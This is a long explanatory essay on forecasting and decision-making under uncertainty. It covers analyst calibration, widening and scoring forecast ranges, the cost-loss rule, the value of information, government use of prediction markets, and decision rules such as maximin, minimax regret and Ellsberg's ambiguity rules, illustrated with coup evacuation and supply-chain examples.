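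Smaller studies of American analysts, which Friedman reviews, had mixed results. In 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation, analysts were overconfident at first and then improved. In 99 forecasts on various subjects, they were overconfident on some and underconfident on others. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* argues that blanket warnings against overconfidence will mostly push analysts into underconfidence, which makes their assessments less useful to decision-makers.

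### Correcting by one's own record

Forecasters should correct their forecasts using their own record. For each event, the forecaster writes down a probability and a deadline, and describes the event clearly enough for someone else to judge whether it happened. Once enough forecasts have closed, the forecaster checks their calibration. If the 80% forecasts came true 65% of the time, the next forecast that would have been 80% should be nearer 65%. If they came true 95% of the time, it should be higher than 80%.

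A short record can make a well-calibrated forecaster look overconfident. Even if a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, 16 or fewer of their first 20 forecasts at 90% will come true about 13% of the time. With a few dozen forecasts, it is safer to estimate one correction for all of them, such as a single value of a in the formula, than a separate one for each probability. Mandel and Barnes also caution against borrowing a correction from another organisation. Readers who know that a source is timid may already be adjusting its forecasts in their heads, and will then correct them twice unless someone tells them that the forecasts have been corrected.

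A forecaster with no track record can start from the results of people who worked in similar conditions. A quick opinion given in a meeting needs a large correction towards 50%, and Friedman's numbers are a reasonable guide to its size. A forecast that specialists have researched and colleagues have challenged needs a much smaller correction, or none until the forecaster has a record that shows whether they are overconfident or underconfident.

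Records are easier to keep when forecasts contain numbers. The Canadian analysts put numbers in their internal drafts but left them out of the finished reports. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reviewed about a decade of this Canadian research and found that forecasts lost a good deal of accuracy if readers supplied their own meanings for words such as "likely". Correcting a forecast's probability is therefore of little use if readers then interpret the wording differently.

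### Why 90% ranges miss

When most people forecast a quantity, such as the price of oil or the length of an embargo, they give a range that is far too narrow. In experiments, the ranges people give with 90% confidence typically contain the true value only 30% to 60% of the time.

One reason may be that people judge what could happen from the few cases they remember. If someone recalls n comparable cases at random and gives the range from lowest to highest, that range will cover on average (n − 1)/(n + 1) of the possibilities. A range based on five remembered price shocks would cover only 67%. Reaching 90% would take 19 cases, more than most people can recall. Remembering only recent or similar cases makes the range even narrower.

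People also tend to look for evidence that supports their first guess, and they can leave out a whole side of the range of possible outcomes. Haran, Moore and Morewedge's *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (2010) describes an online calculator that the American mortgage company Freddie Mac offered to help people decide whether to buy a home. The calculator rejected any forecast that house prices would fall. Freddie Mac did not change it until December 2010, although by early 2010 national prices had already fallen by as much as 12% in a year.

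### Better ways to ask for a range

Haran and colleagues' remedy is to divide the full range of possible values into bands and ask for the probability of each. For oil, the bands could be below $60 a barrel, $60 to $70, $70 to $80 and so on, and the probabilities must add up to 100%. A computer then finds the smallest group of neighbouring bands that holds 90% of the probability. The table gives the share of ranges in three experiments that contained the true value.

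| What people estimated | When asked directly for a 90% range | When asked for a probability for each band |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington a month ahead | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which American presidents were first elected | 54% | 77% |

The improvement came from wider ranges, since their midpoints were no closer to the truth. For the presidents, the average range grew from 18 years to 36. In the Pittsburgh experiment, asking separately for a low and a high limit worked no better than asking directly for a range.

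Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, doubted that the bands had made people less sure of themselves, since someone who sees eight bands may feel obliged to put a little probability in each. They had people predict football results or other people's preferences, asked some of them to fill in the bands, and then measured everyone's confidence in the same way. Across ten experiments, filling in the bands usually raised confidence slightly. Most people put most of the probability near their first guess and seemed to become more convinced of it. In two experiments, some people first marked which outcomes were possible, and more than 60% of them then gave some probability to outcomes they had not marked.

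The two studies conflict less than they appear to. For a ministry that will use the written range, whether the range contains the truth matters more than whether the analyst feels humble, and the bands do make it more likely to contain the truth. But Haran and colleagues found that coarser bands produced wider ranges, so someone has to choose the bands carefully before the analyst sees them. They also found that people who had used bands went on to give wider ranges when asked directly, but Hu and Simmons could not reproduce this effect. Their volunteers were not experts, and nobody yet knows whether specialists would react in the same way.

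Another method is to give the analyst a range and ask how likely it is to contain the answer. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004) found that overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged a given range instead of producing their own. An interviewer can use this to build a 90% range. If the analyst gives oil a 70% chance of ending between $75 and $90, the interviewer offers wider ranges until the answer reaches 90%. The benefit seems limited to this method, and people return to narrow ranges when they produce their own.

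### What training achieves

In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) tested a commercial course on 70 Canadian analysts. The course takes three to four hours and includes repeated quizzes with feedback. In one exercise, participants give a 90% range, then choose between winning $1,000 if the range contains the true value and spinning a wheel with a 90% chance of winning $1,000. Anyone who prefers the wheel is less than 90% confident in the range and should widen it. Participants also assume that their answer is wrong and explain why.

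Before and after the course, the analysts answered questions about city populations. They gave 90% ranges for some cities, and for others they answered true or false and stated how confident they were. At first they were overconfident about the ranges and underconfident about the true-or-false answers. After the course their ranges were much better calibrated, but they were even more underconfident about the true-or-false answers. Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course lowered confidence in general and did not teach analysts to recognise when they were right.

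That can still be worth paying for if an organisation knows its staff give ranges that are too narrow. The study had no untrained group for comparison. Most analysts took the second test within a few days of finishing the course, so the study cannot show whether the gains last.

Feedback may teach more when people repeatedly forecast the same kind of quantity. In an experiment on forecasting numerical series, Bolger and Önkal-Atay (2004), in *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions*, found that people improved mainly by learning how noisy the series were, and not just by giving very wide ranges. A customs analyst who forecasts monthly metal shipments could learn this way, but one who forecasts how long an embargo will last may see only a couple of embargoes in a career.

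### Widening a range after making it

The forecaster can also correct a range by arithmetic, whatever method produced it. When Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa tested people's 50% ranges in the 1960s, about twice as many true values fell outside the ranges as inside, so they were in effect 33% ranges. Writing down the range that comes naturally and then widening it by a fixed factor is better than telling people to spread their ranges out, because then nobody knows how much they have already widened them.

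If errors follow a bell curve, a range must extend 0.43 standard deviations on each side of the centre to contain the truth 33% of the time, and 0.67 to contain it half the time. A forecaster whose 50% ranges contain the truth only 33% of the time would therefore need to widen them by a factor of about 1.5. For something that cannot fall below zero, such as a price, ratios work better than differences. Suppose this forecaster's 50% range for oil is $70 to $100. The centre is the square root of 70 × 100, or about $84, and each end is a factor of 1.195 away from it. Raising that factor to the power 1.5 gives 1.307, and a corrected range of $64 to $109.

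The factor of 1.5 suits an average person, so a forecaster with a record should calculate a personal one. Someone whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time needs to roughly double their width, because 60% of a bell curve lies within 0.84 standard deviations of its centre and 90% lies within 1.64. This calculation is unreliable for ranges meant to be almost certain, because political shocks produce extreme values more often than a bell curve implies. The usual shortcut for a 95% range is to triple the width of the corrected 50% range, which here gives about $37 to $187, but even that range may miss too often.

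### Scoring a range

A forecaster judged only on how often the range contains the truth could do well by always saying that oil will cost between $1 and $1,000. The interval score, where lower is better, discourages this by penalizing wide ranges as well as misses. For a range meant to contain the truth with probability 1 − α, the score is the range's width plus 2/α times the distance by which the truth falls outside it. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so each dollar outside the range adds 20 points.

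Take one forecaster who expects oil to cost $75 to $90 and another who expects $60 to $120.

| Range | Score if the price is $82 | Score if the price is $110 |
|---|---|---|
| $75 to $90 | 15 | 15 + 20 × 20 = 415 |
| $60 to $120 | 60 | 60 |

If $82 and $110 are the only possible prices, the narrow range has the better expected score if the chance of $110 is below about 11%. But a forecaster who gives $110 more than a 5% chance can beat both ranges by widening the narrow one to cover $75 to $110, which scores 35 at either price.

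The 5% comes from the penalty. Raising the upper limit by a dollar always adds one point to the score, but it removes 20 points if the price ends above the limit. Raising the limit therefore lowers the expected score as long as the price has more than a 5% chance of exceeding it. The same reasoning applies to the lower limit. The forecaster gets the lowest expected score by leaving a 5% chance on each side, which means reporting the range they believe has a 90% chance of containing the price.

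One large miss can dominate the average score, so comparing two forecasters takes a long record. A single score of 415 outweighs 27 scores of 15 combined. The scores are also in the units of the forecast, so an error in dollars cannot be averaged with an error in months without rescaling. The penalty also doesn't reflect how much a miss harms the user. If $110 oil would bankrupt a refinery, the refinery may reasonably ask for a limit that the price has only a 1% chance of exceeding.

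### Ranges too wide to use

Decision-makers often object that a very wide range is uninformative. A minister who hears that an embargo could last between a week and five years may well not consult the analyst next time. There is evidence that readers rate wide ranges poorly even when the ranges are correct. In a psychological experiment in the 1990s, people learned that the American government had spent $22.5 billion on education in 1987. They then judged which of two earlier estimates was better, $18 to $20 billion or $20 to $40 billion. Most chose the first, which was close but did not contain the true figure.

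Their choice was defensible, because a planner given a range of $20 to $40 billion might expect $30 billion, which is further from the truth than anything in the narrower estimate. But forecasters who know that readers like precision will supply it, which may be another reason why 90% ranges are too narrow. The Canadian analysts seem to have balanced the two demands fairly well. They were cautious, but they gave few probabilities between 40% and 60%, which would have told their readers little.

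Whether a range is too wide depends on the decision. An oil price range of $60 to $120 is useless to a trader who wants to know whether oil will rise next month. It is enough for an airline that has checked it can survive at $120, and it gives an airline that would fail at $100 a reason to change its plans. If the range is too wide to settle the decision, the forecaster should say so rather than narrow it, which would only hide the problem.

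Forecasters can make a wide 90% range more useful by adding a 50% range inside it, as central banks do with the shaded bands of a fan chart. For example, a price forecast of $78 to $88 with 50% confidence and $60 to $120 with 90% confidence shows where the price is most likely to be and how far it could stray.

A political forecast often needs a separate range for each way an event could turn out. Suppose an analyst expects oil to cost $75 to $90 if exports from the Gulf continue and $100 to $130 if a war stops them, and gives the war a 15% chance. The overall 90% range is about $75 to $120, but the price is unlikely to fall between $90 and $100, near the middle of that range. A buyer who sees only the overall range might budget for $97, which is too much if exports continue and too little if war stops them.

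## When is a weak forecast still worth acting on?

A wide or doubtful forecast is good enough to act on if every probability in its range leads to the same choice. To check this, the decision-maker needs to know what the precaution costs and how large a loss it would prevent.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a company has staff in a country where a coup is possible. Evacuating them costs €2 million whether or not the coup happens. If they stay and it does happen, the company loses €50 million, a figure that covers ransoms, lawsuits and whatever value it puts on harm to its people. If the chance of a coup is p, staying costs an average of €50 million × p, so evacuating is cheaper when p is above 2/50, or 4%. In general, a precaution that costs C and prevents a loss L is worth taking when the chance of that loss is greater than C/L.

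| Chance of a coup | Average loss if staff stay | Cost of evacuating | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | €1 million | €2 million | Stay |
| 4% | €2 million | €2 million | No difference |
| 10% | €5 million | €2 million | Evacuate |
| 15% | €7.5 million | €2 million | Evacuate |
| 40% | €20 million | €2 million | Evacuate |

A forecast of 10% to 40% is very wide, but the company can act on it because even 10% is well above the threshold for evacuating. A forecast of 2% to 15% is narrower but less useful because it includes values on both sides of the threshold. On average, the company would save €1 million by staying if the probability were 2%, and €5.5 million by leaving if it were 15%. If the company trusts a central estimate, such as 7%, it can evacuate on that basis. If it has no reason to prefer one number to another, it needs either a better forecast or a decision rule that does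 not use probabilities.

In 2026 Sentinel, a group of forecasters that watches for large-scale risks, put the chance of more than 5,000 deaths among Pakistani security forces that year at 3.4%, with a range of 0.1% to 15%. An aid agency that would leave only at 20% could stay, because the whole range is below that threshold. The forecast would not settle the decision for an agency that would leave at 4%, because the range extends both below and above 4%.

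Meteorologists have long used the cost-loss rule. Palmer and Richardson (2014) apply it in *Decisions, decisions…!* to a governor who may have to evacuate a coastal city before a hurricane. They note that the loss can include human suffering, but that someone has to put a number on it. The rule also assumes that the precaution prevents the whole loss. If evacuation would prevent only 80% of it, the threshold rises to €2 million/€40 million, or 5%. A company that the loss would bankrupt should act at a probability below the threshold, because losing €50 million is more than 25 times as bad for it as losing €2 million.

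When a 4% risk is enough to justify acting, it is risky to rely on a hurried assurance that there is "no chance." The officials in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* were often wrong when they felt certain, so such an assurance does not show that the risk is below 4%.

### The cost of false alarms

A company that evacuates whenever the risk is 10% will evacuate unnecessarily nine times in ten. After a few of these false alarms, staff may refuse to leave. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, added this problem to the cost-loss rule by assuming that fewer people obey warnings as false alarms become more common. In one case, the cost of acting was 1% of the potential loss, so under the ordinary rule a warning would be issued at a 1% risk. Once disobedience was taken into account, the best threshold was about 30%, and using it cut the average cost by more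 than half.

That case assumed that high-probability forecasts were fairly common and that people were only moderately impatient with false alarms. When the event was rare and people were very impatient, raising the threshold saved less than 5%, because they ignored nearly all warnings anyway. Roulston and Smith had no data on how quickly people stop listening, so their model supports setting the threshold above C/L but can't reliably show how far above. False alarms are probably a bigger problem for a government asking a city to leave than for a company that can order its staff home.

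### The value of information

The value of information is the most a decision-maker should pay to learn something before choosing. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes it, for someone who cares only about average results, as the expected monetary benefit of finding out first. The value is zero if no possible finding would change the choice.

Suppose the company thinks the chance of a coup is either 2% or 15% and considers the two equally likely. The average is 8.5%, so without further research it evacuates and pays €2 million. A consultant offers to find out which figure is right. If it is 2%, the company stays and loses €1 million on average. If it is 15%, the company evacuates for €2 million. The average cost with the consultant's help is €1.5 million, so the research is worth up to €0.5 million.

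Suppose the company starts with a range of 10% to 40%, and the consultant offers to replace it with a single figure. That figure is worth nothing, because the company would evacuate at any figure in that range.

A perfect forecaster, who could say for certain whether the coup will happen, would still be valuable, because the answer might be "no". With this forecaster, the company would pay for evacuation only when needed, at an average cost of pC. Its best choice without help costs C or pL, whichever is smaller. The most it should pay the forecaster is the difference between these two costs, which is €1.92 million at 4% and €1.2 million at 40%. Real forecasters are imperfect, so these figures are upper limits on what any of them is worth. The limit is highest at the threshold, where the company is least sure what to do.

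Claims about the value of better forecasting often leave out whether it would change a decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* quotes Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, as saying that one percentage point of extra accuracy would be worth tens of billions of dollars, because the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost trillions. This is true only if the extra accuracy would have led to different decisions about those wars.

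Overall accuracy scores can also mislead a buyer of forecasts. If the true chance of a coup is 8% and a forecaster says 1%, the expected Brier score is worse by only 0.005. But the company will keep its staff in place and face an average loss of €4 million, when evacuating them would have cost €2 million. Palmer and Richardson explain that a standard version of the Brier score measures a forecast's average value to users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Companies and governments that fear coups or wars mostly have thresholds near 0%. They should therefore check how often events happened when the forecaster gave them a 1% to 10% chance.

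### Do governments and companies act on forecasts?

American intelligence agencies paid for good forecasts and then hardly used them. From 2010 to 2020 they ran a prediction market on their classified network, where about 4,300 people traded points instead of money and made some 190,000 forecasts. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) draws on interviews with 25 officials who knew about the market or IARPA's forecasting tournament. One estimated that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited the market, and none knew of any attempt to use the tournament's forecasts in a report.

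Of the 25 interviewees, 60% blamed bureaucracy and careers for their colleagues ignoring the prediction market. They said analysts gained nothing by citing it, and it threatened senior staff because it gave their views no extra weight. Interviewees also blamed decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities (56%) and people not knowing how accurate the forecasts were (48%). Only 8% said the tools were hard to use. Most had worked with forecasting projects or knew the researchers, so they may have been unusually sympathetic to forecasting. They could also be wrong about why their colleagues ignored the market.

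One interviewee argued that most high-stakes choices do not depend on whether the chance of an event is 20% or 40%. By the cost-loss rule, this is right whenever the decision's threshold is outside that range. The company that evacuates at 4% would evacuate at either probability. *How the U.S. Government Can Learn to See the Future* (Ciocca, Horowitz and colleagues, 2021) suggests that a rise from 10% to 20% in the risk of war with China might lead a president's adviser to recommend stronger deterrence. The two views are compatible, but checking either one requires knowing the threshold for the decision. Another interviewee complained that the tools made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful".

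Ciocca and colleagues count a dozen forecasting projects that two American government research agencies started between 2008 and 2018, nearly all of which ended. In 2003, the Pentagon had cancelled a planned prediction market on events in the Middle East after senators objected to betting on terrorism. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Precision-Guided Predictions* (2026), the bad publicity made it harder to use such markets in intelligence analysis.

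Britain started its own forecasting tournament for officials, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* reports that 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts, using only public information. The government did not publish the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether they affected any decision. Cosmic Bazaar has since closed, though its work may resume at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, according to Ingber's *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies*.

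Ingber also describes a Swedish forecasting site, Glimt, where members of the public answer questions from Ukrainian officials. Some of the answers go into Ukraine's analysis of public sources. Starting with the user's questions may be a better way to get forecasts used, but the evidence comes from Adam Siegel, whose company makes forecasting software for governments.

People often ignore good advice. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of more than 100 books and articles, describes an experiment in which forecasters received high-quality advice from an algorithm. Those with national security experience were more likely to disregard it, and their forecasts were less accurate than the others'. The review presents strong evidence that some methods improve accuracy, but cautions that greater accuracy does not always lead to better policy.

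Google and Microsoft have run small prediction markets for their staff, and anyone can now read prices on the public exchanges. An analysis in the magazine Asterisk (2026), by the person who set up Google's current internal market and now runs an AI forecasting company, found that about 90% of trading on Kalshi is on sport. More than 80% of trading on Polymarket is on sport, cryptocurrency prices or elections. After removing subjects such as these from about 194,000 markets, he found 6,797 that might be useful to someone.

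Demand was clearest for markets that track risks, which numbered 2,821 and had $3.8 billion in trades. He thinks energy traders and shipping companies benefited most from them during the 2026 Iran war, often through press reports. He also considers 196 markets on tariffs useful. Other accurate markets added little. For example, most of the money in markets on the economy was on American interest rates, which financial futures already predict. Kalshi's weekly questions on Covid cases attracted few traders and apparently no hospitals or health agencies.

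This evidence covers trading and press coverage, not decisions that the prices changed. A price could have helped in June 2025, when prediction markets put the chance of American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites that week at 58%, while many Middle East experts dismissed the prospect. The strikes took place. A company with staff in Iran that would act on a 4% chance would not have needed to know whether the price was accurate, because even 20% would have been enough. By contrast, the author cannot see who would act differently if the Democrats' chance of winning the Senate were 45% instead of 41%.

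### Is a rough number better than none?

Friedman (2019) argues in *War and Chance* that officials make worse decisions when they avoid assessing probabilities. The cost-loss rule supports this view, since a manager who keeps staff in place is acting as if the risk were below 4%, even if nobody states a probability. If the manager writes one down, colleagues can challenge it.

Words can also hide an estimate that has already been made. In 1961 the American military chiefs privately gave the planned invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were good. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017), Friedman, Baker and colleagues analysed 888,328 tournament forecasts and found that rounding them to the broad categories that analysts' phrases represent made them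 less accurate. Broad categories are especially unhelpful when the threshold for acting is low. On one seven-step scale, "remote" covers 0% to 14%, so a company that evacuates at 4% cannot tell from that word whether to leave.

Sceptics reply that numbers make guesses look like measurements. A 2007 American intelligence estimate left numbers out because they "would imply more rigor than we intend", and in 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts not to use percentages to express likelihood. Sceptics also worry that analysts who think in words will make mistakes when they have to use numbers.

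Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested both concerns on 407 national security officials, mostly senior military officers, and 3,017 paid online participants. In the first experiment, people read fictional proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike or aid to a local army. Some saw the probabilities in words and others as percentages. They rated their support for acting, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales. If numbers create false confidence, people who saw percentages should have supported acting more and waiting less.

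| Group | Change in support for acting when people saw percentages |
|---|---|
| 208 officials at the National War College | −0.10, which could easily be chance |
| 199 officials at Air University, who read one version of the hostage rescue | −0.81, from 5.33 to 4.52 |
| 1,458 online participants | −0.45 |

The officials at Air University also became more willing to wait, with average support rising from 3.14 to 4.11. The other groups moved in the same direction, but by less.

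Percentages therefore did not make people reckless. The evidence that they made officials less willing to act comes almost entirely from one version of the hostage rescue, which was also the only proposal that the War College group clearly supported less when given percentages. In that version, the hostages had a 65% chance of being at the site and, if they were there, an 80% chance of coming out alive. Readers could multiply these numbers to find that the chance of success was only 52%, which they could not do with "likely" and "very likely". This may explain the result, though the experiment did not test it. The experiment also did not show that people who saw percentages chose better, since the proposals had no right answers and waiting can be a mistake.

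The second experiment supported the sceptics. The War College officials and 1,561 online participants judged how likely statements were to be true, such as that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some answered in percentages and others chose from seven phrases. The officials' Brier scores were 14% worse with percentages, and the online participants' were 11% worse. Officials who used percentages gave answers that were on average 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for those who used phrases, so using numbers made the officials more overconfident.

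Most of this harm came from the weakest forecasters. Without the worst-scoring quarter of officials, the gap fell to 5%, and among the better half the difference could have been chance. The gap also depends on the number assigned to each phrase, and another reasonable conversion reduced it to 6%. Friedman and his co-authors suspect that training would reduce the problem. Decision-makers can therefore safely read numerical forecasts, but an organisation should be careful about whom it asks to produce them.

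A rough forecast can be worse than the base rate, and a decision-maker who has a base rate should then use that instead. Palmer and Richardson found that, for European rain in the summer of 2014, a single forecast without probabilities was worse than the base rate for users with very low or very high thresholds for acting. Forecasts with probabilities helped a much wider range of users, but meteorologists can check theirs against thousands of rainy days. A company that fears a coup has far fewer cases to check against. If its only forecast is a guess from someone with no track record, the share of similar countries that had coups in recent years may be a better number to compare with 4%.

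## How can one choose without trusted probabilities?

When a forecast cannot settle a choice, a decision-maker can use rules that require no probabilities or rules that use a range of them. These rules often lead to different choices because each is based on a different assumption about what the decision-maker should guard against.

Suppose a manufacturer buys all its magnets from one country. It can keep doing so, split its purchases between that country and others, or stop buying there. The table gives its profit over the next few years in millions of euros.

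| Plan | Open trade | Tariffs | Embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 100 | 40 | −100 |
| Split | 80 | 60 | 10 |
| Move out | 50 | 50 | 45 |

### Expected value and the break-even

If the firm trusts its forecasters, it can multiply each payoff by its probability and add up the results. Suppose the forecasters put open trade at 80%, tariffs at 15% and an embargo at 5%. Staying is then worth 0.80 × 100 + 0.15 × 40 − 0.05 × 100, or €81 million on average. Splitting is worth €73.5 million and moving out about €50 million, so the firm should stay.

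The best plan depends on the chance of an embargo, q. If the chance of tariffs stays at 15%, the chance of open trade is 0.85 − q. Staying is then worth 100 × (0.85 − q) + 6 − 100q = 91 − 200q on average, splitting is worth 77 − 70q, and moving out is worth 50 − 5q. Staying and splitting are equal when 14 = 130q, so staying is best only if q is below about 11%. Moving out is best only if q is above about 42%, and splitting is best in between.

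| Chance of an embargo | Stay | Split | Move out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91 | 77 | 50 |
| 5% | 81 | 73.5 | 49.8 |
| 20% | 51 | 63 | 49 |
| 45% | 1 | 45.5 | 47.8 |

As with the magnet reserve, the decision depends on whether the chance of an embargo is nearer 5%, where staying is best, or 15%, where splitting is best. The payoffs are estimates too. If staying through an embargo would cost €150 million instead of €100 million, the break-even chance of an embargo drops from 11% to about 8%. If tariffs have a 30% chance instead of 15%, the break-even drops to about 6%.

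Expected value is a sound rule for a firm that makes many such choices, since good luck on some will offset bad luck on others. Like the cost-loss rule, it also works for a single choice if the whole range of forecasts is on one side of the break-even point and the firm can absorb the possible loss.

### Equal weights

A firm with no probabilities could treat the three futures as equally likely. Writers usually name this rule after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Staying then averages 13.3, moving out 48.3 and splitting purchases 50, so the firm splits its purchases, though moving out is nearly as good.

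The answer depends on how the firm lists the futures. Suppose it counts an embargo on raw metals and an embargo on finished magnets as two separate futures with the same payoffs. Embargoes now get half the weight instead of a third. Splitting now averages 40 and moving out averages 47.5, so the firm moves out, although it has learned nothing about the country's intentions.

Defenders of the rule reply that the planner should choose a list in which the futures seem equally likely. This is reasonable, but it requires a judgement about probability, which the rule was meant to avoid. Equal weights make sense when the futures are alike in every way that matters, for example if a government is about to restrict one of six similar metals and the firm can't tell which. They suit the supply table badly because the political changes people ask about usually don't happen.

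### The worst case

Under a more cautious rule, maximin, the planner picks the plan whose worst payoff is highest. The worst payoffs are −100 for staying, 10 for splitting and 45 for moving out, so the firm moves out. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out the mathematics of maximin, including in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950).

The main objection to choosing by the worst case is that one remote disaster can determine the choice. The firm would still move out if the chance of an embargo were one in a million, and under open trade it would earn half of what it could have earned by staying. The choice also depends on which disasters the planner thinks of. Suppose the planner adds a war in the country that the firm would move to, with payoffs of 90 for staying, 40 for splitting and −120 for moving out. Splitting then has the best worst case, however unlikely the war is. Deciding which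 disasters are plausible enough to include is a rough judgement of probability.

Defenders of maximin reply that extreme caution suits some decisions. It does, but the table shows how easy it is to overstate this. If a loss of €100 million would bankrupt the firm, it has a good reason not to stay. That risk gives it no reason to move out rather than split, because it would survive an embargo either way. Maximin is easiest to defend when the worst outcome is intolerable, the safe plan costs little and the planner has a short, credible list of dangers.

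The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise that scores each plan by a weighted average of its best and worst payoffs. In the supply table, the firm stays if it gives the worst payoff a weight below about 15%, splits if the weight is between 15% and 46%, and moves out if it is higher. The weight measures the planner's pessimism, so no evidence could show that it was wrong. The rule also ignores outcomes between the best and worst, including what tariffs would do to a firm that stayed.

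### Regret

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage suggested judging a plan by its regret, which is how much less it yields in a given future than the best plan for that future. Under open trade the best plan earns 100 and splitting purchases earns 80, so splitting has a regret of 20. Minimax regret means choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

| Plan | Open trade | Tariffs | Embargo | Largest regret |
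|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 20 | 145 | 145 |
| Split | 20 | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| Move out | 50 | 10 | 0 | 50 |

The firm therefore splits. In *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, a review of models that combine the economy and the climate, Cai (2025) describes maximin as often too conservative and minimax regret as less so. Economists have used minimax regret to choose climate policies and to plan spending on agricultural research.

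One argument for regret is that it ignores money the firm would receive anyway. Suppose the government promises every manufacturer €100 million if there is an embargo, whatever its plan. The promise does not change the gap between any two plans, so the regrets stay the same. But the worst payoffs become 0 for staying, 60 for splitting and 50 for moving out, so a firm that uses maximin would switch from moving out to splitting. Someone who favours maximin could answer that a firm may reasonably change its plan when it has less to fear from an embargo.

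Minimax regret also has a weakness, which the statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954: adding an option that nobody wants can change the ranking of the others. Suppose a manager suggests buying a hoard of magnets to resell in an embargo, with payoffs of −20 under open trade, 0 under tariffs and 70 in an embargo. The hoard's largest regret is 120, so the firm would not choose it. But it raises the best possible payoff in an embargo from 45 to 70, which raises the largest regret for splitting from 35 to 60. The largest regret for moving out is still 50, so the firm now moves out instead of splitting.

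Comparing plans only two at a time avoids this problem, but the firm can then end up preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A simpler solution is to leave out options that the firm would never take. The effect is also less absurd than it looks, because if an embargo happened, a critic could fairly say that the firm had turned down a chance to make €70 million.

TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommends the rule to elected politicians, who may have to justify their choices afterwards, and notes that RAND's policy analysts use it often. In the original table, no critic could show that splitting had cost the firm more than €35 million. That limit protects the person who chose the plan, so the public should be wary of the rule when a minister's fear of blame conflicts with the country's interests.

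Adding a war or a hoard changed the answer without changing any of the original payoffs, so drawing up the table matters as much as choosing a rule. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, argues that decision theorists have given little advice on this step, while engineers and policy analysts have given a good deal. In an example based on Boston's reservoirs, researchers set a target of 95% reliability and worked backwards to find the combinations of rainfall and temperature at which the existing system would miss it. That left two futures to assess, one too dry to meet the target and one wet enough. The manufacturer could work out how long an embargo it could survive with its present suppliers, then consider only longer ones.

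### Ranges of probabilities

Most forecasters know something, but too little to give a single probability. Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) showed how people behave in this position. He described two urns, one holding 50 red and 50 black balls and the other holding 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A person bets on a colour and wins $100 if a ball of that colour comes out.

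Most people did not care which colour they bet on, but for either colour they preferred the urn with known contents. No probabilities can explain this. If the known urn is better for betting on red, the chance of red in the unknown urn must be below 50%. If it is also better for betting on black, the chance of black must be below 50% too, but the two chances have to add up to 100%. Knight had imagined the same comparison forty years earlier and thought that a person facing the unknown urn would have to treat the colours as equally likely.

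Ellsberg only asked people informally, but later experiments generally confirmed his result when people stood to win money. When they stood to lose it, some studies found that most people preferred the unknown odds, so his result may not apply to embargoes. Ellsberg called the quality that people dislike "ambiguity". It is high when information is scanty, unreliable or conflicting, and one of his examples was how a new president will perform.

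Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, turned this dislike into a precise rule. The decision-maker keeps every set of probabilities that seems possible, works out each plan's expected value under each set, and picks the plan whose lowest expected value is highest. Suppose the manufacturer puts the probability of tariffs at 15% and of an embargo anywhere between 0% and 20%. All three plans have their lowest expected value when the embargo probability is 20%, where staying is worth 51, splitting 63 and moving out 49, so the firm splits.

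This rule is the same as expected value when the range shrinks to one number, and the same as maximin when the firm cannot rule out any probabilities. Gilboa and Schmeidler quote Wald's view that his rule is generally reasonable when the probabilities do not exist or the experimenter does not know them.

The rule also explains why people hedge. A bet on either red or black from the unknown urn could be worth as little as $0, but half a bet on each colour pays $50 whichever ball comes out.

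Some choices don't require caution even when the probability is known only as a range. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice "objectively rational" if its expected value is at least as high as the alternative's at every probability in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its lowest expected value is at least as high as the alternative's lowest. Staying and splitting are both better than moving out at every probability from 0% to 20%, so optimists and pessimists can agree to drop moving out. The choice between staying and splitting depends on temperament, since staying is better below 11% and splitting is better above it.

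The rule's weakness is that the top of the range determines the choice. With a range of 0% to 10%, the firm stays, by 71 to 70. With a range of 0% to 45%, it moves out. One pessimistic adviser who insists on 45% could therefore make the firm replace all its suppliers.

Ellsberg's own rule is older and less sensitive to such advisers. It takes a weighted average of a plan's expected value at the best estimate and its lowest expected value across the range, giving the best estimate more weight the more confident the person is in it. With a best estimate of 5% and a range of 0% to 20%, staying has an expected value of 81 at the best estimate and 51 at its lowest, while splitting has 73.5 and 63. Under this rule, the firm should stay only if it gives its best estimate more than about 62% of the weight.

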